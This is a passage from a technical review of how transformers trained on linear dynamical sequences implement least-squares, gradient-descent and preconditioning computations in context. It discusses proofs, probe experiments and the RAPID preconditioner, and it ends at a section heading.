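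Long contexts are another possible cause of linear behavior. Softmax attention over infinitely many independent Gaussian tokens is exactly linear in the query, apart from a constant, because exponential weights only shift the mean of a Gaussian distribution, by an amount proportional to the query. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) prove that attention over a finite context approaches this limit as the context grows, and that training also stays close to it.

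This result does not explain the replacement experiment. The observations in a sequence are not independent, since each is a rotated copy of the one before, and the context length was always four times the dimension. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) shows that a single optimal softmax head approximates linear attention when the context is much longer than the dimension, but not when their ratio is fixed. Small scores are therefore the more likely explanation, although only the trained models' weights could confirm it.

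### Least squares or retrieval?

An induction head can predict from the same bound pairs without fitting anything, by averaging the observations that followed similar earlier ones. If the factor β in its softmax is small, its prediction is close to that of one gradient step, so an induction head is a distinct alternative to least squares only when β is large enough to favor close matches.

In the basic task, suppose the head finds an earlier observation at distance r from the current one and predicts the observation that followed it. W preserves distances, so without noise the prediction is also wrong by exactly r. To keep the squared error to at most 10% of an observation's squared length, the earlier observation has to be within about 18 degrees of the current one.

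Such matches quickly become rare as the dimension grows, because a rotation in n dimensions generally turns n/2 planes at different speeds, and all the angles must return close to their current values at the same time. The table assumes that the first observation is spread evenly over the planes.

| Dimension | One close match in about | Pairs that least squares needs without noise | Context in the replacement test |
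|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 earlier observations | 2 | not tested |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 34 million | 20 | 80 |

Because of the curse of dimensionality, retrieval needs exponentially more data as the dimension grows, while least squares needs only proportionally more. Von Oswald and colleagues illustrated the effect by running both predictors on their sequences at several noise levels, with tuned settings for each. A ten-dimensional sequence of 50 observations will usually contain no close match, so close matching cannot explain the low error of the seven-layer model. In four dimensions, retrieval is more competitive and the later softmax layers were less linear. The smaller models may therefore have relied partly on similarity, but the experiment doesn't test that.

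For a linear rule, least squares is better in every dimension. Retrieval is better when the rule is nonlinear, no earlier layer has learned suitable features, and the sequence is long enough to return close to its earlier states. Retrieval also suits tasks in which only one position matters. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a task whose answer depends on a single token at a random location. Softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on this task, but linear attention cannot.

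With discrete symbols the two methods can coincide. If each symbol is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the Gram matrix is diagonal and contains the number of times each symbol has occurred as an input. Regularized least squares then predicts

(sum of the successors of the current symbol) / (number of its earlier occurrences + 1/λ),

which is an average over exact matches, shrunk slightly toward zero. Retrieval can be equally refined. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that an induction circuit can implement analogues of the smoothing methods that classical language models use to improve on raw counts. Evidence of retrieval in text therefore does not count against least squares as clearly as it would in the continuous tasks.

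### A similar task with several rules

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on noise-free sequences that follow random orthogonal rules in five dimensions. On new rules, the model's error at early positions closely matched that of the pseudoinverse predictor, which is least squares without a penalty.

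This confirms that a standard transformer can predict as well as least squares on such data, but it is weak evidence about how the transformer does so. Without noise, the pairs seen so far determine W in the directions they cover. In every other direction, an outcome and its opposite are equally likely, so the best guess is zero, which is also what the pseudoinverse gives. The pseudoinverse is therefore the best possible predictor here, and any sufficiently good method would match it. Matching the errors of an imperfect solver, as in the comparisons of von Oswald and colleagues, is more specific evidence of the mechanism.

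In their main experiments, Daniels and colleagues mixed segments from several rules in one sequence and marked each segment with an arbitrary label. Some segments continued earlier segments. A single least-squares fit to such a sequence would blend the rules, so the model has to select the relevant data.

It learned two ways of doing this. It used the label to predict the first observation of a resumed segment, and for later predictions it mostly inferred the rule from the observations. When the researchers swapped in the label of another segment, the first prediction followed the wrong rule, but later predictions were hardly affected. When they constructed sequences in which the first observation of the resumed segment fitted every earlier rule, the model predicted the second observation badly, even though the label identified the rule.

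They pruned the network separately for each prediction and found two small circuits that shared no connections. The circuit for the first observation kept 200 of about 33,000 connections, and the circuit for the second kept 40. Each did far worse on the other's prediction. A transformer can thus combine retrieval with prediction from a fitted rule, so evidence that it does one does not rule out the other.

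### Reuse on labelled examples

If a trained model contains a regression procedure, that procedure should also work on regression problems that do not come from a sequence rule. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues took models trained on sequences of 224 observations and, without retraining them, presented regression examples as if they were successive observations. For each test, they drew a new orthogonal W and independent random inputs, computed the targets y(i) = W x(i), and measured the error only where the model had to predict a target.

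The false pairs created by token binding can explain why the error rose briefly before it fell. Three labelled examples, for instance, produce five bound pairs:

- x(1) → y(1), x(2) → y(2) and x(3) → y(3), which are correct.
- y(1) → x(2) and y(2) → x(3), which are false.

In n dimensions, a correct pair determines W in one direction and removes about 1/n of the squared error of always predicting zero. A false pair fits an unrelated vector where zero would have been a better guess, which adds about 1/n. The two effects roughly cancel at first. As the number of pairs approaches n, their inputs overlap more, and least squares needs large entries in Φ̂ to fit them all, including the false ones. The error then rises above that of predicting zero. In ten dimensions, it peaks after about five labelled examples, and regularization lowers the peak. With more than n pairs, the map can no longer fit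 them all, and the false targets begin to average out.

They never stop mattering, however. After N examples, the correct pairs contribute about N W to the sum of targets times inputs, and the false pairs contribute about zero. But both kinds of pair add their inputs to the Gram matrix, which approaches 2N times the identity. The fit therefore approaches

Φ̂ ≈ N W / 2N = W/2.

Its predictions point in the right direction but are half as long as they should be, so the squared error levels off at a quarter of the error from predicting zero. Least squares on the correct pairs alone would be exact after ten examples.

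Von Oswald and colleagues' control, least squares fitted to the same mixture of pairs, has a similar error curve. This is better evidence that the transformer is doing least squares than the early rise in error, because retrieval could also produce a rise. With one example in memory, a nearest-match predictor would repeat an unrelated target and do worse than predicting zero. The group calls the rise "early ascent" and notes that it also occurs in large language models, but this doesn't show that false pairs cause it there.

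### What a separator and a prefix repair

The group kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the separator token that follows each example, for 5,000 steps, on the regression error. The case where this token is a vector of zeros partly explains why it helps. Each false pair y(i) → x(i+1) then becomes y(i) → 0 and 0 → x(i+1). The second has zero input, so it contributes nothing. The first has a target of zero, which does no harm early on, so the initial rise should disappear. But y(i) still counts in the Gram matrix, and the fit still approaches W/2. No fixed separator can change this for a solver that weights all neighboring pairs equally. To bring the error below a quarter, the token would have to affect the model in some other way, for example by changing the softmax weights.

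The group then trained a prefix of 20 tokens, placed before the first example. It improved performance further, mainly on the early examples. A least-squares solver could use such a prefix as artificial data. In ten dimensions, 20 tokens are enough to present each coordinate direction once, each followed by a token of zeros. These pairs would act like a stronger penalty and keep Φ̂ small while real examples are scarce. The effect would fade as examples accumulate, which fits the finding, but the trained prefix may work differently.

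The two-layer hybrid model, which has a built-in least-squares solver, could also use the examples without retraining but predicted suboptimally, and both the separator and the prefix improved its predictions. This supports the view that the weakness comes from how the pairs are formed, not from softmax layers solving the regression badly. However, prompt tuning trains new parameters on regression problems, so only the results without added tokens show what next-token training alone produced.

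### Two tasks in a row

The group also presented examples from one matrix, W₁, followed by examples from another, W₂. The model's error on the second task fell as it processed more examples from W₂, although its training had never included such a switch.

Least squares predicts this. Leaving false pairs aside, after N examples of the first task and M of the second the fitted map is approximately

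Φ̂ ≈ (N W₁ + M W₂) / (N + M).

Right after the switch, the model applies the wrong matrix, and its squared error is about twice that of predicting zero. The error falls to half that of predicting zero when the second task has as many examples as the first, and to an eighth when it has three times as many. Recovery is slow because the solver never discards the first task. A method that favors recent pairs would also recover, but faster, so the speed of recovery is more informative than whether the model recovers.

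The model of Daniels and colleagues was trained on sequences that did contain switches, and it learned to handle them better. Early in training, previous segments clearly interfered with predictions on a new one. After about two million training sequences, the model began to restart properly, and its error on a third segment eventually approached its error on the first. Some interference remained, and it grew with the number of earlier segments. Softmax transformers therefore do not always fit one map to the whole context, an approach that suits training data in which one rule holds throughout.

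### How general is the procedure?

The model still learned from the pairs when it was reused on independent inputs, so it does not depend on the inputs forming a trajectory. In the training sequences, each observation was a rotated copy of the previous one, apart from noise. A method could have exploited this regularity, which independent inputs lack.

Much else about the test matched training. The new W came from the same distribution, so it was again orthogonal and the targets had the same norm as the inputs. The inputs had the same distribution as the first observation of a training sequence. A procedure specialized for orthogonal matrices could pass this test, whereas least squares should also work for matrices that stretch some directions and shrink others.

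Such matrices would make a more demanding test, but failure would be hard to interpret. A Chebyshev solver's coefficients suit a certain range of eigenvalues. If W doubled the length of every vector, the targets, which also serve as inputs in the false pairs, would add four times as much to the Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues could then leave that range, and the iteration could diverge even if the model had been solving a least-squares problem. Matrices that change lengths only moderately would test generality more fairly, especially if the researchers also ran the control with its trained coefficients on the same data and checked whether it failed at the same point as the model.

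## When does training produce a least-squares solver, and when does it not?

In the experiments so far, the generator drew a new W for every sequence, so a model had to infer W from the sequence itself. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained models on sequences that all followed one fixed orthogonal W and started from different random observations. Training can store this W in the weights, so a model can predict these sequences without learning a solver.

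### A control with one fixed rule

The signs of a solver disappeared. A single linear attention layer had far lower error than one step of gradient descent. All the trained models reached very low error early in the sequence, whereas least squares needs about ten pairs to do so in ten dimensions. The weights were less structured, and in a six-layer model the probe for the preconditioned input did worse overall and barely improved from layer to layer.

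A linear attention layer can only add up products, but two heads are enough to apply a stored W. Suppose one head computes Σ W s(i) s(i)ᵀ s(t) and the other subtracts Σ W s(i−1) s(i−1)ᵀ s(t). Everything cancels except the newest term:

W s(t) ‖s(t)‖².

This is the correct prediction multiplied by the squared length of the observation, which averages 10 but can be scaled down by the weights. On noise-free sequences, such a layer would have about 14% of the squared error of always predicting zero, at every position. One gradient step has more than a third of that baseline error even at its best position. The trained layer may use other weights, but it doesn't need to infer the rule.

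A single mesa-layer also outperformed the optimization algorithms here, even though it has a built-in solver. It could do so by storing W in its weights and using s(i) as the key and W s(i) as the value. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the fitted map would then agree with W in every direction the sequence has covered, starting from the first observation.

The control makes the earlier probe results more convincing because it shows that training a stack of linear attention layers on such sequences doesn't automatically produce a rising probe. The change in the weights is weaker evidence. Almost any good method would produce clean blocks when W is new for every sequence, and the blocks could disappear under a fixed W simply because it makes some directions special.

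Von Oswald and colleagues tested only the two extremes, using either the same matrix for every sequence or a new one each time. On other tasks, transformers change from memorizing to generalizing as the number of rules grows. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports this for several tasks, including linear regression, and Gibson and colleagues reported it for transitions between states. A similar change probably occurs with orthogonal matrices, but we don't know how many matrices it would take.

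### Rules that shrink the observations

In another variant, von Oswald and colleagues again drew a new W for every sequence, but gave it eigenvalues between 0.3 and 0.9 instead of making it orthogonal. Without noise, such a W eventually shrinks every observation toward zero, but it can enlarge some at first. About 2% of the sequences reached very large values, which they clipped to the range from −2 to 2.

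The trained models again showed signs of a least-squares solver. A single layer matched one gradient step, and its weights had a clear structure. In six-layer models, a probe recovered the preconditioned input more accurately in deeper layers and with longer contexts, and the preconditioning construction accounted for the model's error. A mesa-layer outperformed every other model.

The group calls these results preliminary, but they address a weakness of the basic task. In that task, W is orthogonal and preserves dot products, so plain gradient steps on the map can make the preconditioned input easier to decode. With a contracting W, which does not preserve dot products, such steps largely fail to explain rising probe performance.

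### A convergence proof for one layer

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved when next-token training makes a single linear attention layer converge to one gradient step. They simplified the problem as follows:

- The sequences have no noise, and W is diagonal. Its entries are random complex numbers of absolute value 1, so W rotates each coordinate by its own angle.
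- Each token already contains s(t) and s(t−1), and the layer divides its output by the number of pairs, t−1.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the expected loss.
- All the relevant weights start at zero except for two blocks. One is a times the identity and compares s(i−1) with s(t). The other is b times the identity and passes on s(i).

The one-step construction uses these same two blocks when Φ₀ is zero, so the layer already takes one gradient step, with learning rate ab/(t−1), before training begins. The theorem gives the conditions under which training preserves this form and the learning rate that training reaches.

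The answer depends on the distribution of the first observation. Write x_j for its j-th coordinate. If we multiply one coordinate by any powers of up to three others, the product must average zero. Three further averages must be finite and the same for every coordinate:

κ₁ = E[x_j⁴], κ₂ = E[x_j⁶], κ₃ = Σ E[x_j² x_r⁴], with the sum over all r ≠ j.

Independent coordinates with the same distribution, a mean of zero and finite moments meet this condition. A standard normal distribution is one example.

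Under this condition, every weight outside the two blocks has zero gradient throughout training, and so do the off-diagonal entries within them. Only a and b change. They follow gradient flow on the function (c₂ − c₁ab)²/(2c₁), where c₁ and c₂ depend on the moments and the sequence length. This function is not convex, but Zheng and colleagues prove that the flow reaches a minimum, where

ab = κ₁ / (κ₂ + κ₃ m).

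Here m is the average of 1/(t−1) over the training positions, which approaches zero for long sequences.

The theorem shows that the gradient step is stable under training, but not that training would reach it from random weights. Simulations by Zheng and colleagues give some evidence on that. When they started from random weights, the two blocks still became diagonal. The diagonal entries differed between coordinates, like a separate learning rate for each, and the test results were the same as before. But W was also diagonal in these simulations, which favors diagonal weights.

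### Why the trained step can still predict badly

After a long context, the rotations of different coordinates average out against each other, so the layer's prediction for coordinate j is the correct value multiplied by ab x_j². This factor should be 1, but no single value of ab can make it 1 for all sequences, because x_j varies between them.

For a standard normal first observation, κ₁ is 3 and κ₂ is 15, so ab approaches 1/5 in long training sequences. Since x_j² averages 1, the ratio of the predicted to the correct value averages 1/5. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a normal distribution of any variance, and a longer test context doesn't improve the ratio. The ratio understates the layer's accuracy because it weights small and large coordinates equally. The layer's squared error is 40% of the error from always predicting zero.

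Accurate prediction requires a stronger condition. For every first observation and every W, the following must hold as the context grows:

(κ₁/κ₂) [ Σ s(i) s(i)* / (t−1) ] s(t) → s(t), with the sum over i from 1 to t−1.

The star marks the conjugate transpose, so the bracket is the Gram matrix divided by the number of pairs. Zheng and colleagues show that, given the earlier moment condition, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the layer to learn the sequences. It requires all nonzero coordinates of the first observation to have the same absolute value, which rules out the normal distribution and most other common ones. In their example of a distribution that meets it, one randomly chosen coordinate is c or −c and the rest are zero. Least squares needs no such condition because it divides by each sequence's own Gram matrix.

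The simulations used 10,000 training sequences, each with 100 five-dimensional observations, and three starting values for a and b. The starting values did not affect the product ab.

| First observation | Scale | Learned ab | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | σ = 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.05 | One fifth of the correct value on average |
| One nonzero coordinate, c or −c | c = 0.5, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 0.25 | Correct |

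### When training leaves plain gradient descent

Zheng and colleagues also studied sequences that always start with a vector of ones, which violates the moment condition because products of ones don't average to zero. When they held the off-diagonal entries of the two blocks fixed, training again converged to one gradient step. They proved that without this restriction, training cannot converge to one gradient step from any initial weights, because the off-diagonal entries have nonzero gradients at any such point.

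In the simulation, the two blocks became dense with strong diagonals, which amounts to a preconditioned gradient step. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this happens more generally. Their proof that training departs from plain gradient descent covers only the vector of ones, so it does not establish that training generally does so outside the condition. The practical difference may be small in long contexts. With a vector of ones, x_j² is always 1, so a plain gradient step becomes exact as the sequence grows, and the off-diagonal entries can help only while the context is short.

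Dense weights also appear in a discrete version of the problem. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave a linear attention layer several sequences of zeros and ones that followed the same random transition probabilities. For sequences of length two, the best weights were denser than for regression on independent inputs. For longer sequences, they derived the best solution in an enlarged parameter space, but proved that finding weights that implement it in one layer is NP-hard in general. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so this result doesn't show that ordinary training finds poor weights.

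### Other solutions to the same training problem

Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) had already studied the loss for noise-free sequences that start with a vector of ones, in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* They assumed the matrices W commute, which makes them diagonal in one shared set of complex coordinates. For paired tokens, with each active block fixed to be a multiple of the identity, they proved that the weights with the lowest loss implement one gradient step from zero. This result identifies the best weights of that form, whereas Zheng and colleagues studied training itself.

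The layer in this proof does not divide by the context length. For long sequences, its best learning rate is about 3/(2T), where T is the longest context, so its predictions are too small for the first two thirds of the sequence and too large after that, by up to 50% at the end.

With plain observations as tokens, the best solution is not gradient descent at all. Sander and colleagues gave the layer learned positional weights and made the second-to-last observation the query. In each complex coordinate, the rule multiplies the observation by a number λ of absolute value 1. Multiplying the newest observation by the complex conjugate of the previous one gives λ exactly, and multiplying λ by the newest observation gives the next one. This takes a single pair and one head per coordinate. If W consists of real rotations of fixed planes, one head per plane is enough, through the identity

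2 cos θ R(θ) − I = R(2θ),

where R(θ) rotates the plane by the angle θ.

This shortcut works because every W uses the same axes and only the angles are unknown. In the basic task of von Oswald and colleagues, the axes also change from sequence to sequence. The data and the architecture therefore determine which method gives the lowest loss, and next-token training alone does not favor gradient descent over other methods.

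Even for this single layer, the theory of training is incomplete. If the positional weights are fixed at their best values, a known theorem implies that training converges from almost every starting point. If training also adjusts the positional weights, convergence has been proved only in a one-dimensional case, although it occurred in the experiments.

Sander and colleagues also trained linear-attention models of one to six layers on general orthogonal matrices in five dimensions, with paired tokens. They compared each model with as many ordinary gradient steps as it had layers. The shallowest models were competitive, but beyond three layers gradient descent was better by orders of magnitude. This seems to conflict with the six-layer model of von Oswald and colleagues, which matched an accelerated solver. The architecture may explain the difference. Sander and colleagues used one head per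 layer and three slots per token, while von Oswald and colleagues used four heads and four slots. Improving both the prediction and a working copy of the current observation takes two heads and a spare slot. In the tests of Sander and colleagues, a full transformer with softmax attention and MLPs outperformed gradient descent.

### What depth allows

*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* gives more precise results on depth, for noisy sequences whose W has eigenvalues strictly between 0 and 1. After T observations, the squared distance between the prediction and W s(T) is at most of order log(T)/T for some linear transformer with a number of layers proportional to log T, even for the hardest such W. Least squares achieves nearly the same rate. This error excludes the noise in the next observation, which no model can predict.

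The proof constructs a transformer that runs Richardson iteration, with one step per layer. Logarithmic depth is enough because each step removes a fixed share of the remaining solver error. With a condition number of 10, for example, the best fixed step size removes about a third of the squared error per layer. A context ten times as long then needs only about six more layers for the solver error to shrink as much as the statistical error.

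The lower bound for a single layer applies to one-dimensional sequences when some of the layer's weights are fixed at zero. It again arises because no single learning rate suits every sequence. With noise of variance 1, the observations eventually have variance 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.1 for w = 0.3 and 5.3 for w = 0.9. A learning rate that is right for one of these rules is wrong by a factor of almost five for the other. With independent regression inputs, the variance doesn't depend on the rule, so training can build the right correction into the weights. The bound doesn't settle whether some fixed number of layers above one would be enough for contexts of any length.

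These bounds describe what suitable weights can achieve, not what training produces. The literature review in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) likewise describes several results on dynamical and autoregressive data as approximation guarantees. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) has the closest result on training deep models. It proves that gradient flow converges if the model is deep enough and starts from suitable values, but it reduces the training loss to a function of two numbers and studies a different task. No one has yet proved that multi-layer transformers trained on next-token prediction converge to the preconditioning construction.

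One obstacle to a proof is the complexity of the loss. A linear attention layer multiplies three factors that each depend on the observations, so its squared error involves sixth powers, which is why sixth moments appear in the theorem of Zheng and colleagues. Each further layer can triple the degree, so the loss of a six-layer model can involve powers up to 1,458. A proof would also have to allow for training to end at different solutions, since a model that improves its prediction at every layer can be as accurate as one that improves it only at the last.

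During the training of Daniels and colleagues' 12-layer softmax transformer, its errors at early positions on new orthogonal rules gradually approached those of the pseudoinverse predictor. But its abilities to restart on a new rule and to recall an earlier sequence appeared abruptly.

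## What have other studies found about preconditioning inside trained transformers?

Several other studies report that trained transformers precondition regression problems, but they use the word for three different computations:

- A *stored preconditioner* is a fixed matrix in the weights. Base optimization fits it to the training distribution, and the model applies it to every context.
- A *context inverse* is an approximation of A⁻¹ that the model computes afresh from each context, as in the preconditioning construction.
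- *Data conditioning* changes the examples from layer to layer, so that each layer receives an easier problem than the one before.

A stored preconditioner corrects only what all contexts have in common. If the inputs are Gaussian and the stored matrix makes them vary equally in all directions on average, a high-dimensional context with four times as many examples as dimensions still has a condition number of about 9 because of random sampling. In the basic task of von Oswald and colleagues, a stored preconditioner cannot help because the average Gram matrix across sequences is already a multiple of the identity. Evidence for stored preconditioners therefore doesn't support their reconstruction.

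*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* compares transformers with Newton's method. This comparison fits a context inverse better, because Newton's method inverts each context's own matrix. The transformers still matched the method's convergence rate when the targets contained noise.

### Early findings

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023; first released in December 2022) reported data conditioning first. It matched multi-layer linear-attention models with a variant of gradient descent called GD++. In each layer, GD++ takes a gradient step and also replaces every input x(i) with x(i) − b G x(i), where G is the Gram matrix and b is a tuned number. An eigenvalue μ of the Gram matrix then becomes μ(1 − bμ)², so large eigenvalues shrink more than small ones as long as bμ stays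 below 1. With 25 examples per context, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7 over 10,000 tasks, and a trained model used a b of about 0.1. By the formula, one such step reduces the ratio between the ends of this range from about 80 to 16. For a two-layer model that used the same weights twice, averaging the trained weights with those of GD++ did not reduce accuracy. Averaging failed for a five-layer model, so the evidence there is that its predictions closely match those of GD++.

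Ahn and colleagues found that, for one linear attention layer and Gaussian inputs, the weights with the lowest loss implement a gradient step with a stored preconditioner. If the inputs have variance μ(i) along the i-th principal direction and each context has n examples, the preconditioner multiplies that direction by 1/[μ(i)(n+1)/n + S/n], where S is the sum of all the variances. With many examples, this multiplier approaches 1/μ(i), the exact correction for the average context. With few examples, the S/n term limits it. For variances of 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 and 20 examples, the preconditioner amplifies the weakest direction about 5 times as much as the strongest, whereas 1/μ(i) would amplify it 16 times as much. For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points at which the layers combine a stored preconditioner with GD++. At a critical point, the gradient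 of the loss is zero or comes arbitrarily close to zero. Three-layer models approached such weights in training and reached nearly zero loss. However, the researchers had fixed many of the weights in advance, and they proved that the loss can have several critical points.

Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that GD++ is as fast as a Newton-type method, then tested linear transformers on a problem that GD++ handles badly. Each context had 20 examples in ten dimensions, and the noise level varied between contexts, so the best regularization penalty did too. GD++ predicted about as well as regularized least squares with one fixed penalty. Less restricted linear transformers adjusted to the noise, and with five or more layers they matched or outperformed regularized least squares with a penalty estimated from each context. One term in these models shrinks the targets by a factor that depends on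 the sum of their squares, and that sum tends to be larger when there is more noise. The changes a transformer makes to the data can therefore regularize a problem as well as condition it.

### A softmax model that conditions its examples

These three studies mainly analyzed linear attention. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (November 2026), Lutz, Haris and colleagues reported data conditioning in a softmax model. Each context has 15 examples with 15-dimensional Gaussian inputs and noise-free targets, followed by a query whose target the model must predict. Fifteen examples are just enough to determine the answer, and the problem is badly conditioned, with a median condition number of about 3,000. At that condition number, 30 steps of Chebyshev iteration could still leave 60% of the initial error in the worst direction.

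The models have up to 30 attention layers, each with one head, and no MLPs or normalization. Each token contains an input and its target, and there is no causal mask between examples. The group trained ten models at each of nine depths and analyzed those with 30 layers.

The researchers built random rotations into the models to make them easier to interpret. Let the rows of X be the inputs and y the list of targets, so that Xw = y for some unknown w. For any orthogonal matrices U and V, we can replace X with UXV, y with Uy and the query x with Vᵀx without changing the answer. U mixes the examples, and V mixes the input coordinates. In every forward pass, each layer draws a new U and V, computes attention on the transformed problem and rotates the result back. Training with these rotations discouraged weights that depend on particular coordinates.

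After training, two numbers described each layer well. One is a factor γ that multiplies the dot products between examples to give the attention scores. The other is a step size α that multiplies the layer's output. With H = XXᵀ, the matrix of dot products between examples, a layer computes

K = softmax(γ U H Uᵀ) and C = I + α Uᵀ K U,

and then replaces X with CX and y with Cy. Because X is square, H has the same eigenvalues as the Gram matrix.

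This update preserves the solution. If Xw = y, multiplying both sides by C gives (CX)w = Cy, so w also solves the new system. If C is invertible, the new system has no other solutions, because (CX)w′ = Cy then implies Xw′ = y. The entries in each row of K are positive and sum to one, so its eigenvalues are at most 1 in absolute value. C is therefore invertible whenever α is between −1 and 1.

The new matrix of dot products is

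H′ = (CX)(CX)ᵀ = C X Xᵀ Cᵀ = C H Cᵀ.

A change of this form, with an invertible C, is a congruence. It keeps H symmetric and its eigenvalues positive, but it can change the sizes of the eigenvalues and therefore the condition number.

For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) with w = (2, 1) have targets 2 and −1. Then H = [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1], with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 and a condition number of 9. Adding half of each example to the other changes the inputs to (0.6, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.6) and the targets to 1.5 and 0, which w still fits exactly. The new inputs are equally long and at right angles, so the condition number is 1.

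The step works because the two inputs point in nearly opposite directions, so adding them cancels most of what they share. A layer can do something similar if α is positive and γ is negative, because a negative γ makes softmax favor the most negative dot products. Lutz and colleagues found that a layer usually improves the conditioning if α and γ have opposite signs and α is between −1 and 1. 80% of the layers met these conditions, and the median layer among them lowered the condition number on 95.5% of the test problems.

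The same rule produces the prediction. Each layer adds a combination of inputs to the query and the same combination of targets to the prediction slot, which starts at zero. The dot product of w with the query therefore changes by the same amount as the slot. If the layers shrink the query to zero, the slot ends at the negative of the correct answer, and the model flips the sign at readout.

### How well the rule fits

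The researchers replaced the weights of all 30 layers at once with the two-number form, which reduced about 30,000 weights to 60 numbers. With the same rotations, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's with an R² above 0.98. The mean squared error changed by 0.0064, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Replacing all the layers at once is a harder test than the one by von Oswald and colleagues, who replaced one softmax layer at a time.

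In both versions, the median condition number fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. It sometimes rose again, particularly in the last layers. The training loss depended only on the final prediction, so it did not directly penalize poor conditioning of the examples in those layers.

The group also compared the models with two classical solvers: gradient descent with a tuned step size, and conjugate gradient, which adapts its steps to the problem. Each solver ran for as many steps as the model had layers. As depth increased, the transformers' error fell along a different curve from either solver's. At 30 layers, the errors of separately trained transformers on the same problems correlated at about 0.8 with each other, but below 0.5 with those of either solver.

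The difference from conjugate gradient is less informative for the deepest models, because conjugate gradient solves a 15-dimensional problem exactly within 15 steps, apart from rounding errors. The comparison also did not include Chebyshev iteration, GD++ or a Newton method. The case for the new rule therefore depends mainly on the replacement test.

The deeper models also came closer to computing a context inverse. For a fixed context, a 30-layer model's prediction is almost linear in the query, and its response in each eigendirection of the Gram matrix is close to that of exact least squares, even where the eigenvalue is small. Data conditioning can thus compute a context inverse, so a probe for A⁻¹ s(t) might succeed on a model that uses either data conditioning or a context inverse.

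### From the transformer to RAPID

C depends only on H and the random rotation, not on the targets or the query. Lutz and colleagues could therefore turn the update into a standalone algorithm, RAPID, which preconditions any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and needs no trained network. Each step does the following:

1. It mixes the rows and columns with a fast random rotation.
2. It finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row, which identifies another row.
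3. It adds a small multiple of that other row to the first, and treats the columns in the same way.

On synthetic matrices with 1,024 dimensions, 500 RAPID steps reduced the condition number from 10,000 to about 5 or 6. RAPID also improved all 31 matrices that the group took from a collection of real-world problems. After 500 steps, conjugate gradient needed an average of 41 iterations on these, down from 266. A RAPID step takes at least about as much computation as one of those iterations, so RAPID saves time only if many problems share the same matrix.

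The group proved that an idealized version reaches any fixed condition number in a number of steps roughly proportional to the dimension and to the logarithm of the initial condition number. This proof and the tests show that the update is useful, but they are not evidence that ordinary transformers use it.

### How far this carries over to next-token models

The study independently supports the idea that transformers can learn to condition a regression problem. A different group found this in a softmax architecture trained with a loss that measured only the prediction. However, the learned update differs from the one in the preconditioning construction, which changes only the query. It is closer to the rule that Lutz and colleagues had extracted from linear-attention models in 2025, which also changes the examples from layer to layer.

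The softmax update is guaranteed to preserve the solution only if some w fits every example exactly. When the targets are noisy and there are more examples than dimensions, no w fits them all, and mixing the examples can change how much each error counts. This problem did not arise for the 2026 models because their data had no noise. In the basic task of von Oswald and colleagues, the observations are noisy and there are up to 49 pairs for ten dimensions, so the softmax update could give a worse fit than least squares.

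The random rotations are a larger concern. If the second input in the example were (0.8, 0.6), the dot product would be positive, and adding half of each input to the other would raise the condition number from 9 to 81. Randomly mixing the two examples first makes the dot product negative half the time. The rotations therefore help with the conditioning as well as making it readable, and RAPID keeps them as one of its steps. Unlike linear attention, softmax attention gives a different output without U. A softmax transformer without built-in rotations may learn another method.

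The models also received labelled examples and could see all of them at once. A causal mask alone would not prevent this kind of update, since a position could combine its pair with earlier pairs and still have a valid equation for w. But U mixes earlier examples with later ones, so the researchers would have to change their method before applying it to next-token models.

### Learned momentum

Chebyshev iteration also requires a momentum term whose coefficients change from step to step. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, Cai and Cao (2026) showed that training can produce such a term. Their model is a single linear attention layer that runs for up to 24 steps. At each step it estimates w and writes the estimate into the sequence, where the next step reads it. They trained the model first to imitate gradient descent and then to bring each estimate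 close to the true w.

After the second stage, the model closely matched the heavy-ball method, which is gradient descent with momentum, even though none of its training examples used momentum. The heavy-ball coefficients varied by step, as in Chebyshev iteration, but minimized the average error over the training distribution instead of the worst-case error. Cai and Cao also proved a version of the result for special starting weights, with one block of weights frozen and at least ten times as many examples as dimensions.

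The result depended on how they trained the model. After the first training stage alone, or without positional encodings to mark the steps, the model performed about as well as gradient descent. When they skipped the first stage, training broke down numerically.

This supports the Chebyshev term only by analogy. Cai and Cao's model keeps all its earlier estimates in the sequence, and training corrects each of them. A deep transformer that predicts the next observation must carry the previous estimate from layer to layer, and the loss measures only its final output. Vladymyrov and colleagues' linear transformers are a closer parallel, because their momentum-like term acts across layers. They store the accumulated gradient in the examples by adding it to each input, scaled in proportion to that input's target. The evidence for next-token models is less direct, because von Oswald and colleagues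 matched the transformers' errors with a tuned Chebyshev solver but did not identify a momentum term in the trained weights.

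## Does the mesa-layer work in language models, and what would that show?

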